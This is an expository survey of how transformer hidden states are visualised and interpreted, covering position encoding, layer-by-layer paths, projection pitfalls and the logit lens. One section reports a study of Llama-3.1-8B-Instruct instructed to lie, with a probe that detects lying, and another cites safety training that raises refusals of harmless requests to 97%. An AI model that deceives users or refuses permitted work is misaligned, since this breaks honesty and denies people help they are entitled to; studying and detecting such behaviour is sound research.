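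### Models with no position encoding

A causal model can learn word order without position encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a model of this kind with 1.3 billion parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.10, compared with 13.05 for the same design with learned position embeddings.

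They then trained a small classifier at each layer to guess a token's position from its hidden state. It did no better than chance at the first layer but improved greatly within four layers. By the middle of the network, it was about as accurate as for the model with position embeddings. In every model, much of this information disappeared in the last layers. A bidirectional model had a perplexity of 147 without position encoding, against about 4 with it. Haviv and colleagues think the causal model in effect counts the tokens each position can attend to, a number that is the same everywhere in a bidirectional model.

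Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, describe another way in which causal attention can reveal order. Suppose attention simply averages all the vectors so far, and these have equal length and unrelated directions. The average of the first m vectors and the average of the first n, with m smaller than n, then have a cosine of

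√(m/n)

because the second average includes everything in the first. The cosine is 0.95 for the 10th and 11th tokens and 0.5 for the 10th and 40th. Neighbouring positions get similar vectors without any training.

Zuo and colleagues found this pattern in small untrained models. They took pairs of earlier tokens and measured how often the nearer one had the higher cosine similarity with the current token. The share was about 0.5 for token embeddings, which is chance, and at least 0.97 after one layer. Training on tasks such as addition and reversing digits weakened the pattern slightly.

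Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, compared position encodings by continuing the training of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in versions with rotary encoding, ALiBi and no position encoding. They then averaged the hidden states at each position across about 32,000 texts. In PCA plots of these averages, only about the first four positions were distinct after the first layer, but all positions were distinct by the seventh.

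The first few tokens seem to act as anchors for the rest. In the version without encoding, removing the position part of the first four tokens from attention raised the perplexity from 7.56 to more than 1,000, while doing the same to roughly the next 250 tokens raised it only to 10.23. In the rotary version, perplexity rose from 6.06 to more than 1,000 when the first four tokens lost their position part, but only to 6.11 when the later ones did. Removing the whole average vector of the first four tokens, including the overall mean, raised the rotary version's perplexity only to 12.28.

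### Position plots of GPT-2 and LLaMA

Ning and colleagues plotted the effect of position in the middle blocks of both of their models. They scaled the hidden states to unit length, averaged them over texts and layers, and reduced the averages to six principal components, whose pairs give 15 two-dimensional plots.

GPT-2's helix was visible in all 15, so the curve extends well beyond three dimensions. In LLaMA, plots of the earlier components showed a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud of later ones, while plots of the later components showed only a shapeless cloud.

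GPT-2's position table can be examined on its own, but rotary encoding exists only inside attention, where its effect mixes with that of the words. Ning and colleagues therefore do not interpret the tail as rotary encoding's counterpart to GPT-2's helix. They point out that hidden states may also become more alike simply because each new token adds less to a growing context.

The averaging formula supports this alternative. It gives a cosine of 0.71 between the 10th and 20th tokens, but 0.995 between the 1,010th and 1,020th. Early positions would therefore spread out into a tail and late ones would crowd together, even without position encoding. The TinyLlama experiments also show that distinct position vectors can form without rotary encoding. Neither result rules out a contribution from rotary encoding in LLaMA.

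The cloud may be partly noise. The LLaMA averages cover 64 texts, and averaging over that many reduces the variation between texts by only a factor of eight. The position part was small in the related Llama 2. Averaging over several thousand texts would show whether the later positions have an order that the noise hides.

### Positions other than the token's number

Some position-like information remains after every method described so far, because it doesn't depend directly on the token's position in the text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a model tracks the number of characters in a line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) looks for the same count in Llama-3.1-8B and finds a helix-like curve after averaging the hidden states and projecting them onto three principal components. The 50th token may be 10 characters into its line in one text and 70 in another,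 so subtracting the average for position 50 doesn't remove the character count. A researcher would have to subtract the average for tokens with the same character count instead.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They tested bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. One-dimensional curves appeared when the model could read the value from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several places in the text, the hidden states formed higher-dimensional shapes or no coherent shape.

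Even a vector reserved for position can come to depend on the words. Lequeu and colleagues built a bidirectional model that used 48 numbers per token for position and 720 for meaning, with only limited exchange between the two. Two dimensions held 94.1% of the variance in the position embeddings. In deeper layers, however, the position vectors of tokens in the same sentence moved closer together, and those of tokens in different sentences moved farther apart. Sentences end at different places in different texts, so this grouping would remain after subtracting an average for each position.

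## How do token vectors change while a sentence is processed?

A language model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, so the vectors for one text form a grid. For a five-token sentence in GPT-2 small, the grid has five columns, one per token, and thirteen rows, one for the input and one for each block. A plot can show how the vectors change along a column or a row. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call the first a vertical path, which follows one token through the layers, and the second a horizontal path, which follows the newest token at one layer as the text grows.

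In a column, each block adds to the previous vector. Along a row, no component turns the state at " weekend" into the state at " I". The model starts " I" from that token's own embedding and brings in information from earlier tokens through attention. A line joining two words on a horizontal plot therefore shows only their order.

As a vector passes through the model's layers, it changes from representing the current token to predicting the next one. In "This weekend I plan to", for example, the vector at " to" starts as the embedding of " to" and ends as a vector for predicting the word that follows. A token's path through the layers may therefore leave its original cluster even if the layers have added no information about that token.

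### The two banks

The sentences "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank was muddy" differ only after "bank". GPT-2's hidden states at "bank" are identical in both, because GPT-2 computes them only from that token and the ones before it. BERT's can differ, because BERT also uses the tokens that follow.

GPT-2's horizontal paths for the two sentences share their first two points and separate at the third. That separation is weak evidence about the meaning of "bank", because the third tokens differ. The paths for two sentences about money would also separate there if one continued with "raised" and the other with "was".

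A fair comparison needs the same token after different contexts, for example "The bank raised its rates. The bank" and "The bank was very muddy. The bank". If the tokeniser keeps each word whole, the added "very" puts the second " bank" at the same position in both texts, so its position embedding is the same in both.

| Vectors compared | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings of "bank" | Identical | Identical |
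| Hidden states at the first "bank" | Identical at every layer | Can differ from the first block |
| Hidden states at "raised" and "was" | Differ, but so do the tokens | Differ, but so do the tokens |
| Hidden states at the second "bank" | Can differ from the first block | Can differ from the first block |

The identical vectors can be used to check the layout. If UMAP places GPT-2's two copies of the first " bank" a visible distance apart, UMAP produced that gap, and similar gaps elsewhere on the plot mean little.

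One pair of sentences can't show that BERT separates the two meanings, because the sentences also differ in their verbs and grammar, and either difference could change the vector. A researcher needs many sentences for each meaning.

### From Elman's networks to BERT

Jeffrey Elman studied hidden states across many sentences in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), using a small recurrent network that he trained to predict the next word. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and feeds its hidden state back in with the next word, so its path from word to word follows a single state that the network keeps updating.

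The training text had 10,000 sentences of two or three words, built from 29 nouns and verbs. Each word had an arbitrary input code, and every pair of codes was equally similar. Elman averaged each word's hidden states over all its contexts and grouped the averages by hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by repeatedly merging the closest items. The tree separated nouns from verbs, then animate nouns from inanimate ones. Since the codes contained no information about word classes, the network must have learned these classes from how the words were used.

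In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman moved on to sentences with relative clauses and used PCA to plot the paths of hidden states. In a plot of the second principal component against word order, sentences with singular subjects stayed apart from those with plural subjects through an intervening clause, until the main verb, which had to agree with the subject. Another plot, of clauses inside clauses, used the first and eleventh components. Elman chose components for the patterns they showed, which is a sensible way to find a hypothesis, but among dozens of components, some will show a pattern by chance.

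*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Reif, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) examines how BERT represents word meanings. Its visualisation tool retrieved 1,000 sentences containing a chosen word and plotted the word's hidden states with UMAP. For "die", the German article, the verb and the gaming piece formed separate clusters. A classifier that used the full hidden states, without UMAP's reduction, provided better evidence than the plot. It compared each new occurrence of a word with the average vector of each sense, and did well on a standard test of word senses.

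van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *VisBERT*, followed whole passages through the layers. They used BERT models trained to answer questions by marking the start and end of the answer in a text. Three datasets covered simple artificial puzzles, ordinary questions, and questions that require combining several facts. For each question and each layer, their tool fits a separate PCA and colours the tokens by whether they belong to the question, the supporting facts, the predicted answer or the remaining text.

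"How Does BERT Answer Questions?" describes four phases. In the early layers, tokens on similar topics cluster. In the middle layers, names cluster with their attributes, and somewhat later the question's tokens join those of the supporting facts. In the last layers, the answer's tokens move away from all the others and the earlier clusters dissolve. When a model gave a wrong answer of the right type, the question had often clustered with the wrong fact. When the answer was completely wrong, the plots often showed a uniform cloud, or the early topic clusters at every layer.

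The last phase is less surprising than the others because the models choose an answer by scoring every token's final vector, so training has to make the answer's vectors stand out. The intermediate phases could be more informative about how BERT reaches its answers, but van Aken and colleagues identified them mainly by looking at plots. They chose PCA over t-SNE partly because its clusters agreed with those that k-means found.

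### Comparing one layer with the next

A separate PCA for each layer can show which tokens lie together at that layer, but not how far a token has moved between layers, because the axes differ from plot to plot. Suppose the tokens' variance is 4.1 along one direction and 4.0 along another at layer 5, and 3.9 and 4.0 at layer 6. The first component switches from one direction to the other, so the plot turns by 90 degrees, and may also be mirrored, although the vectors have hardly changed. t-SNE and UMAP are worse in this respect, since two runs can arrange the same clusters quite differently.

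The simplest remedy is a joint fit, in which the researcher runs PCA once on the vectors from all layers and plots every layer on the same axes. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) does this for six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, after scaling each vector to unit length and centring.

PCA fitted jointly to several layers favours directions with high variance in the pooled data, but a single layer may vary little along them. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, fitted one PCA to thirteen layers of Pythia-160M after scaling the layers to the same overall spread. Sixteen components kept 82.7% of the pooled variance. They kept 79% of a middle layer's variance and 52% of the output's, but only 12% of the input layer's. Tokens plotted on such axes may seem to start in a clump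 and then spread out simply because the axes leave out most of the differences between them at the start.

Another remedy is to fit PCA to one set of vectors and reuse that fit for others. Ning and colleagues recommend this, with fixed axis limits, for comparing a model before and after an intervention. The plots will not show any change along directions that the original fit left out.

Aligned UMAP computes a layout for each layer and penalises differences in a token's position between neighbouring layouts. This makes the plots much easier to follow, but part of their smoothness comes from the penalty, so a token whose surroundings change abruptly may appear to drift gradually.

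Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), in *LayerFlow*, put several of these ideas into one tool. It places a scatter plot for each BERT layer side by side and draws a line from each token's point to the same token in the next plot. The user can choose PCA, UMAP or Aligned UMAP. The tool also connects points that are nearest neighbours in the full space, so a long connecting line reveals neighbours that the layout has pulled apart. (To keep the lines between layers readable, it sometimes shifts whole clusters vertically, which makes the distances between clusters even less reliable.)

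A computational linguist used the tool to examine the words "strike", "cell" and "post" in a collection of 38,405 sentences, and Sevastjanova and colleagues added "active" to check an earlier finding:

| Word | What the layouts showed | What the full space showed |
|---|---|---|
| strike | Three clear clusters with Aligned UMAP, one of them about hunger strikes | Many nearest neighbours lay in different PCA clusters, so PCA did worse here |
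| cell | Phones separate from other cells with both methods; biological and prison cells separate along PCA's second axis in some layers | PCA had the better quality score |
| post | Distinct clusters with Aligned UMAP, even in early layers | Most early vectors were very similar, and many neighbours lay in different clusters |
| active | In the middle layers, "active volcano" separate from "the volcano is active" | The clusters matched |

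The low score for Aligned UMAP on "cell" was misleading because the layout did separate the senses, but some lay so close together that the tool's clustering step merged them. The problem with "post" was more serious, because Aligned UMAP turned very small differences into distinct clusters. A researcher who saw only the layouts could not have told these two cases apart.

The "cell" plots also qualify the earlier findings about word senses. In two layers, PCA separated uses of "cell" in the phrase "cell block" from other uses that meant a prison cell, even though the meaning was the same. The sense labels came from another BERT-based model, so some of the colours may be wrong.

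*Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) uses animation instead of lines between plots. It moves each point from one layout to the next and highlights points whose neighbours in the full space change a lot. The highlights draw attention to changes in the model's vectors rather than to movement caused only by the projection.

### Layers and components in GPT-2 and LLaMA

When a single projection is fitted to all layers together, the layers usually appear in order. Ning and colleagues fitted one PCA per model to the unit-length hidden states from all layers, then plotted averages over texts or over positions. Both GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B showed a clear progression from early to late layers. In GPT-2, the wave from the position embeddings was visible within each layer.

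*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same ordering without averaging. It plotted the last token of questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The points formed smooth curves ordered by depth in all three models.

The order alone is weak evidence of what a model has learned, because the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose every block added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction. The cosine between the streams after m and n additions would be √(m/n), as in Zuo and colleagues' argument about positions. That gives 0.93 after 6 and 7 additions, and 0.29 after 1 and 12. Neighbouring layers would therefore have similar vectors even if the blocks did nothing useful, and PCA would tend to arrange the vectors along a curve.

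Liu and colleagues used the shape of the curve to compare models. They trained models with different shares of safety examples, in which the model refuses harmful requests, and measured the cosine between each model's third principal direction and that of a model trained without such examples. As the share rose to 100%, the cosine fell from 1.0 to 0.75 and the models' refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 63% to 97%. But the cosine is a fragile measure. If the third and fourth principal directions have similar variances, a small change in the data can swap them, and the cosine will fall even if the geometry has barely changed.

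Ning and colleagues' most original finding is that, in the middle blocks of both models, attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy different regions when projected together. They took these outputs before the model adds them to the residual stream. The separation appeared in PCA plots of text averages, with and without scaling to unit length, and in UMAP plots of individual vectors.

The separation between the two groups may have a simple explanation. Each of GPT-2's attention and MLP components adds a learned constant vector, which is the same for every token and remains after averaging over texts. LLaMA has no such constants, but its components' outputs can still have a strong average direction. Subtracting each component's own mean before projecting would show whether anything else separates the groups. If the separation disappeared, it would still be real, but it would reflect only a difference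 in average outputs, which is much simpler than the plots suggest.

### Running UMAP again

A reviewer asked Ning and colleagues whether their UMAP plots were stable, so they ran UMAP repeatedly. It was too slow to run on all 5.8 million LLaMA outputs, so they fitted it to a random 100,000 and then placed a different 500,000 on the finished layout.

The GPT-2 plots looked much the same in every repeat. Of the six LLaMA plots shown, three were unaffected by outliers, two were moderately compressed, and one had its main cluster squeezed into a small area. Attention and MLP outputs stayed separate in all six, but the size and spacing of the clusters varied between repeats.

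The shortest vector had a length of 0.87, compared with a median of 5.73, so the outliers did not come from vectors close to zero, whose directions would be almost random. In the one run that Ning and colleagues examined closely, all the outliers in each text came from a single component. The outlier at the full stop in the pancake recipe came from the MLP of block 20, and those at the formatting symbols came from the attention of block 19. Other copies of the same symbols were not outliers.

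Fitting UMAP to more data produced extreme outliers more often, and with 500,000 vectors they appeared in nearly every run. Ning and colleagues suggest that a few rare vectors cause the outliers and that a small sample often misses these vectors. This explanation would fit the results if there were about 40 such vectors, because a random sample of 100,000 would miss all of them half the time, and a random sample of 500,000 only about 3% of the time.

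But the close examination covered only 15 of the 64 texts and already found 138 outliers. If each of these could spoil a layout, fewer than one in ten samples of 100,000 would avoid them all. So either most of the outliers don't harm the fit, or something else spoils the layouts. A researcher with a single UMAP plot should repeat the run with different samples as well as different seeds.

### Paths through the layers

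A few studies examine a token vector's whole path through the layers. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and ran about 3,000 to 14,000 of them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. They recorded the vector of each chunk's last token after every layer. In a three-dimensional plot of 1,000 chunks, the paths cluster tightly around a common route.

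Researchers tested how many dimensions matter by their effect on the model's predictions rather than by explained variance. After each layer, they kept only the K strongest directions of the vectors, let the model continue and compared its final prediction with the original one. With 256 directions, the mismatch was about 10% of that between predictions for unrelated texts, and it grew quickly with fewer directions. A plot with three axes therefore leaves out most of what the model needs to predict the next token.

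They also found that a simple rule describes how the bundle changes from layer t to a later layer t + τ:

x(t + τ) ≈ R(t + τ) Λ Rᵀ(t) x(t)

Read from right to left, the rule first expresses the vector in terms of layer t's main directions, then stretches each coordinate by the ratio of the spreads at the two layers, and finally rotates the result to match the later layer's main directions. The part of the real vector that the rule doesn't predict looks like random noise, with a variance that grows by about 20% per layer. A linear classifier could barely distinguish the predicted vectors from the real ones. Its accuracy was between 46% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

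The rule describes the bundle of paths better than it describes any single path, because two clouds of points can look alike even if the individual points are in the wrong places. It treats each path's deviation from the common route as noise, but Sarfati and colleagues suggest that a text's meaning may lie in that deviation. If so, the common route, which is the most striking feature of the plot, would be the part least informative about any particular text.

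Their controls help separate the effects of training from the effects of architecture. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the paths also moved away from their starting points, but they were straight and nearly parallel. When only the last twelve layers were reset, the paths stopped at layer 12 and scattered around that point. Random tokens followed a route close to that of real text, though a linear classifier could distinguish the two at every layer. The shape of the route therefore depends on training, but much of it does not depend on the text being meaningful.

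The pattern also held in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, but it failed at the last layer in Mistral and the Llama 3.2 models. Sarfati and colleagues could not explain this failure, but it is a reason to check the last layer separately before joining it to a path.

### Apparent curves

Quemy challenged the idea that the movement is linear. Quemy ran 25,000 Wikipedia articles, each cut to 128 tokens, through Pythia-160M and built a path for each of the 25,268 vocabulary tokens that were sufficiently common. The path for "dog" is the average of the hidden states at every place where the next token is "dog". If the only examples were "he walked the dog" and "she fed her dog", the path would start at the average of the vectors for "the" and "her". It therefore shows how the hidden states change as the model predicts "dog", not how the vector for "dog" itself changes.

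When token vectors were projected onto 16 principal components, a linear map explained a median of 69% of the variation in the steps between layers, while a map that allowed for curvature explained 83%. Most of the difference came from the projection. Quemy built artificial paths that were linear in all 768 dimensions, apart from added noise, and projected them onto the same 16 components. The artificial paths showed 88% of the real paths' apparent curvature.

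A linear map can look nonlinear in a plot that leaves out some of the vector's entries. Suppose each vector has two entries, x and y, and a layer applies the linear map that changes x to x + y and leaves y alone. If the tokens lie on the curve y = x², a plot of x alone will show each token moving from x to x + x². The movement looks nonlinear because the missing entry is the square of the visible one.

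In the full space, curvature accounted for only about 3% of the steps in the averaged paths, but for individual hidden states the median was 17%. Averaging over contexts had hidden much of the non-linearity, while the projection had added some that is absent from the full space. A linear rule therefore describes average movement fairly well, but is less accurate for a particular token in a particular sentence.

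Rare tokens have noisier paths. For a token that occurred five times, the random error at the last layer was 40% of the typical distance between tokens, compared with 2% for tokens that occurred more than a thousand times. A plot that draws both paths with the same line thickness hides this difference.

*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) measured how much token vectors' paths bend without using a projection. It compared the layer-by-layer paths of 100 words with 1,000 random paths per word. In every model tested, the real paths had more sharp turns and were longer relative to the straight line between their ends. This is better evidence of bending than a curved line on a PCA plot, though it does not show what the turns do.

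A token vector can move a long way without changing the prediction much. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the directions with the most variance lie nearly at right angles to the direction that raises the score of the predicted token, especially in early and middle layers. PCA plots the directions with the most variance, so a PCA path can also stay still while the prediction changes completely.

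### True and false statements

Another approach is to choose axes that correspond to a question. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they subtracted the mean vector for false statements from the mean for true ones under each instruction, then measured the cosine between the two resulting directions.

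In the early and middle layers, the directions were nearly parallel. From about layer 9 they diverged, passed through a right angle and ended up almost opposite. PCA plots show this as two arrows turning away from each other, but Yang and colleagues calculated all the cosines in the full space, so the projection did not create the change. The result held for many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. A task about left and right from another person's viewpoint gave a similar pattern.

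They interpret this as the model retrieving the fact and then rotating its representation to suit the instruction. A rotation isn't the only possibility. Suppose the vectors contain one direction for whether the statement is true and another, at right angles to it, for the answer the model is about to give. Honest answers match the truth and lies reverse it. If the two directions have strengths a and b, the cosine between the honest and lying conditions is

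(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

In early layers b, the strength of the answer direction, is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. The cosine is 0 when b equals a, the strength of the truth direction, and −0.8 when b is three times a. The measured direction would appear to rotate even though the truth direction had stayed fixed and the answer direction had grown stronger. Plotting the vectors on separate axes for truth and for the answer could show whether the truth direction rotates or the answer direction grows.

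To test for causes, Yang and colleagues copied the average outputs of selected attention heads from the lying condition into the honest one. Copying the outputs of a few middle-layer heads changed both the answer and the cosine, while copying those of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the behaviour and the apparent rotation share a cause, but do not claim that one causes the other.

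They also tracked individual statements along three axes: truth, the instruction to lie, and success in lying. The paths began close together and separated at around layer 9. A classifier that used only these three coordinates at every layer was 90% accurate at identifying whether the model was honest, lying successfully or failing to lie, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was 77% on instructions worded differently from those in its training data, and 68% on role-play where nobody had told the model to lie, such as playing a salesperson working for commission.

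### From word to word

Horizontal paths are harder to read in current models than in Elman's network. At the last layer, the model uses each hidden state to predict the next token, and the likely next token can change completely from one word to the next.

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, recorded more than 25,000 such paths while Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters reasoned in writing about law, science, mathematics and code. In every field and at both sizes, successive steps had an average cosine of about −0.4. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation, but points in random order would give almost the same value. If the hidden states were unrelated to one another and scattered around a mean with variance s², each step would have an average squared length of 2s². Two successive steps share their middle point with opposite signs, so their average dot product would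 be −s². The cosine would be about

−s² / 2s² = −0.5

A value of −0.4 therefore suggests that neighbouring states are only slightly related, not that the model swings back and forth.

Anderson also counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance:

| Field | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |

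All of these numbers are far above two, so any two-dimensional plot of the paths leaves out a great deal. The comparison between model sizes is less certain, because the value 501 appears three times, which could mean that the calculation had an upper limit. If so, the true value for mathematics might have changed with model size without the figures showing it.

To study how quickly two horizontal paths separate, Jaca and colleagues added a small random change to a prompt's token embeddings and let the model write its answer. The paths stayed close for a while and then separated abruptly, which they interpret as a sign of chaos. Such jumps are expected when a model writes its own text, because a small change has little effect until it alters the choice of one token, after which the model is continuing a different text. A plot of the two paths should therefore mark where the words first differ,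 so that readers can see whether the hidden states separated before the text did.

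## What does the last vector before a prediction show?

Final hidden states usually lie close together when the model predicts similar next words. But if a plot also includes the tokens, the token nearest to a hidden state may not be the one the model predicts.

### Scores and distances

A token's logit, the dot product of the final hidden state h and the token's row w in the unembedding matrix, depends on both lengths and on the angle θ between them:

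logit = w · h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

(Some models also add a constant for each token.) The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Suppose h is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has only two tokens:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Row of the unembedding matrix | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Distance from h | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Cosine with h | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Logit | 6 | 3 |
| Probability | 95% | 5% |

B is nearer to h by distance and by cosine, but A wins because its row is longer. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, uses an identity that shows when this can happen:

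w · h = ½‖h‖² + ½‖w‖² − ½‖h − w‖²

The first term is the same for every token, so the nearest token is sure to have the highest logit only if all the rows have the same length. Mabrok states this condition but then omits it when dividing the space into one region per token. The condition fails in GPT-2 small, where common tokens tend to have shorter rows.

Distances between hidden states and tokens are also partly arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. In the example, A starts further from h than B does. Adding (−1, 1) moves A to (2, 1), exactly onto h, and B to (0, 2). The logits are now 5 and 2, and A still has a probability of 95%.

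The length of h affects only the model's confidence. Doubling h to (4, 2) doubles both logits and raises A's probability to 99.8%, but doesn't change the order of the tokens. Two final hidden states with the same direction give the same ranking of the vocabulary unless the model adds constants to the logits, so cosine distance is usually better for comparing them.

### Grouping by the next word

Training explains why final hidden states group by what comes next. If y is the token that really followed, the loss falls fastest when h moves in the direction

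w(y) − Σ p(t) w(t)

Training pushes the final hidden state towards the row for y and away from the average of all rows, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If " go" follows both "We have to" and "She might", training pushes the two final hidden states towards the same row, even though " to" and " might" are different words. "I plan to" and "I drove to" end in the same word, but training pushes one state towards the rows for verbs and the other towards the rows for places.

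The final hidden state only needs to contain information for predicting the next token, because no attention follows the last block. At earlier layers, a hidden state also has to store information that later positions use through attention.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained models with the same six-layer design to predict the next word, restore masked words or translate. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 of its hidden states with 9,000 from similar words and measured the share of nearest neighbours that came from the same word. In the next-word model, this share fell with depth. In the masked-word model, it fell and then recovered in the top layers, where the model predicts the word at that position. In t-SNE plots, "is", "are", "was" and "were" likewise became mixed in the next-word model and separated in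 the masked-word model. The neighbour counts support what the plots show because they came from the full vectors.

In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) measured the change more precisely in a 12-layer transformer. At each layer, Kim trained one linear classifier to identify the token before the current one and another to identify the next token. The loss for the previous token rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, which means that the probability the classifier typically assigned to the correct token fell from about 12% to 2%. At layer 12, the loss for the next token was 3.69, compared with 5.24 for a baseline that uses only the current token.

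Kim then built models with separate layers for storing context and for making predictions. In one of them, the storage layers kept the earlier token readable to the end, with a loss of 2.03, while in the prediction layers its loss rose to 4.45. This suggests that making predictions displaces the older information. But Kim also found that the current token becomes harder to read with depth even in an untrained network, so some of the fading that Voita and colleagues saw may not be caused by training.

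*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim about the grouping, based on a simplified model that can give each context any vector. If the same set of tokens can follow two contexts, the cosine between the contexts' vectors approaches 1 as training continues, even if the tokens' frequencies differ between the contexts. For example, " go" might follow one context 70% of the time and " stay" 30%, with the shares reversed for the other context. The two vectors would end up pointing in almost the same direction, and small differences between them would encode the frequencies.

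In a four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, the pattern of cosines looked much like the predicted one. The main analysis assumes that vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, and that training continues until the loss can fall no further. GPT-2 small doesn't meet the first condition, since its vectors have 768 entries and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The result therefore describes a tendency, not what a plot of GPT-2 should look like.

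In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for the same tendency in 230 models with between 3.4 and 205 million parameters. They grouped final hidden states by which of 29,233 possible tokens came next. The groups became tighter, relative to the gaps between them, with larger models and longer training. Models with tighter groups also predicted new text better. However, among 21 models that differed only in how the training data were shuffled, tightness explained just 19% of the variation in prediction error.

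The groups did not align with the matching rows of the unembedding matrix. A cluster of states that precede " go" may therefore point in a different direction from the row for " go". This is possible because the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

Colouring the points on such a plot by the actual next token can also mislead. More than half of the sequences in Wu and Papyan's data begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The hidden state at " time" is identical in every sequence with this opening, but its colour changes with the token that follows. Colouring by the model's own top prediction avoids this but is close to circular, because the model computes that prediction from the plotted vector.

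Meaning can shape the groups too, at least early in training. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on toy languages. In the simplest one, each of 800 examples contained a unique number, a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, and the answer was one of eight tokens such as "red circle". Nothing in the training signal indicated that "red circle" and "red square" were related. Still, after 30 passes through the data, examples that shared a colour or a shape had similar final hidden states. After 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened, and similarity depended mostly on whether two examples had the same answer.

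Grouping by answer was generally strongest near the output, while grouping by meaning could remain visible in earlier layers. Large language models usually process most of their training text at most a few times, so they may never reach the late stage of training. A cluster of their final hidden states could reflect shared meaning, a shared next token or both.

### Planes through two tokens

An analyst can watch a prediction form by plotting hidden states on axes that correspond to particular tokens. One such plot follows the hidden state of a sentence's last token through the layers of OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a plane chosen to show two candidate next tokens. In the early layers, the state changes mostly in dimensions that the plot leaves out. In later layers, it moves in the direction of " Mary", the predicted token.

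One way to build such a plane is to take the unembedding rows of the two tokens, a and b, and compute

u = a / ‖a‖

v = the part of b at right angles to a, scaled to length 1

The hidden state's coordinates are then h · u and h · v. Both rows lie in this plane, so the component of h perpendicular to it doesn't affect either dot product. For a final hidden state, the plot therefore shows both logits exactly, which a PCA plot almost never does.

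If the model predicts " Mary", the final hidden state must have a higher logit for " Mary" than for any other token, so the end of the path only confirms the prediction. The more informative parts are the layer at which the state turns towards " Mary" and whether the other candidate was ahead before that.

The plane leaves out 766 of the 768 dimensions. A step in a random direction typically appears at √(2/768), or about 5%, of its true length, so a state that barely seems to move may be changing a lot.

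The plane also leaves out every other token. Suppose the earlier example has a third dimension, with h = (2, 1, 4), and a third token C = (0, 0, 2). Tokens A and B have a zero in the new dimension, so their logits are still 6 and 3. C has a logit of 8, which gives it a probability of 88% and reduces A's to 12%. On the plane through A and B, h is in the same place as before, and A still appears to be the most likely token. Printing the two tokens' probabilities in the full vocabulary beside the plot would reveal the problem.

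### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A researcher can also ask which token a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix W to an intermediate hidden state. Usually this includes the final normalisation:

Full model: logits = W Norm(h + everything the remaining blocks add)

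Logit lens: logits = W Norm(h)

The lens uses all 768 dimensions to rank the whole vocabulary for one hidden state at a time. It complements a plot, which compares thousands of hidden states but in only two dimensions. Colouring each point in the plot by its top token under the lens combines the two.

The logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it works poorly for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125m. In GPT-Neo, it also favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. This matters for the " Mary" plot because a plane through two unembedding rows is in effect a logit lens limited to two tokens. The early wandering in the plot might mean that OPT-125m has not yet formed a prediction, or that it stores the prediction in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't read.

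The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in the same work, adds a correction for each layer:

logits = W Norm(Mh + c)

The researcher keeps the language model fixed and trains the matrix M and the vector c to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In BLOOM-560M, predictions from the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than those from the logit lens. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) found that a similar method works on recurrent language models.

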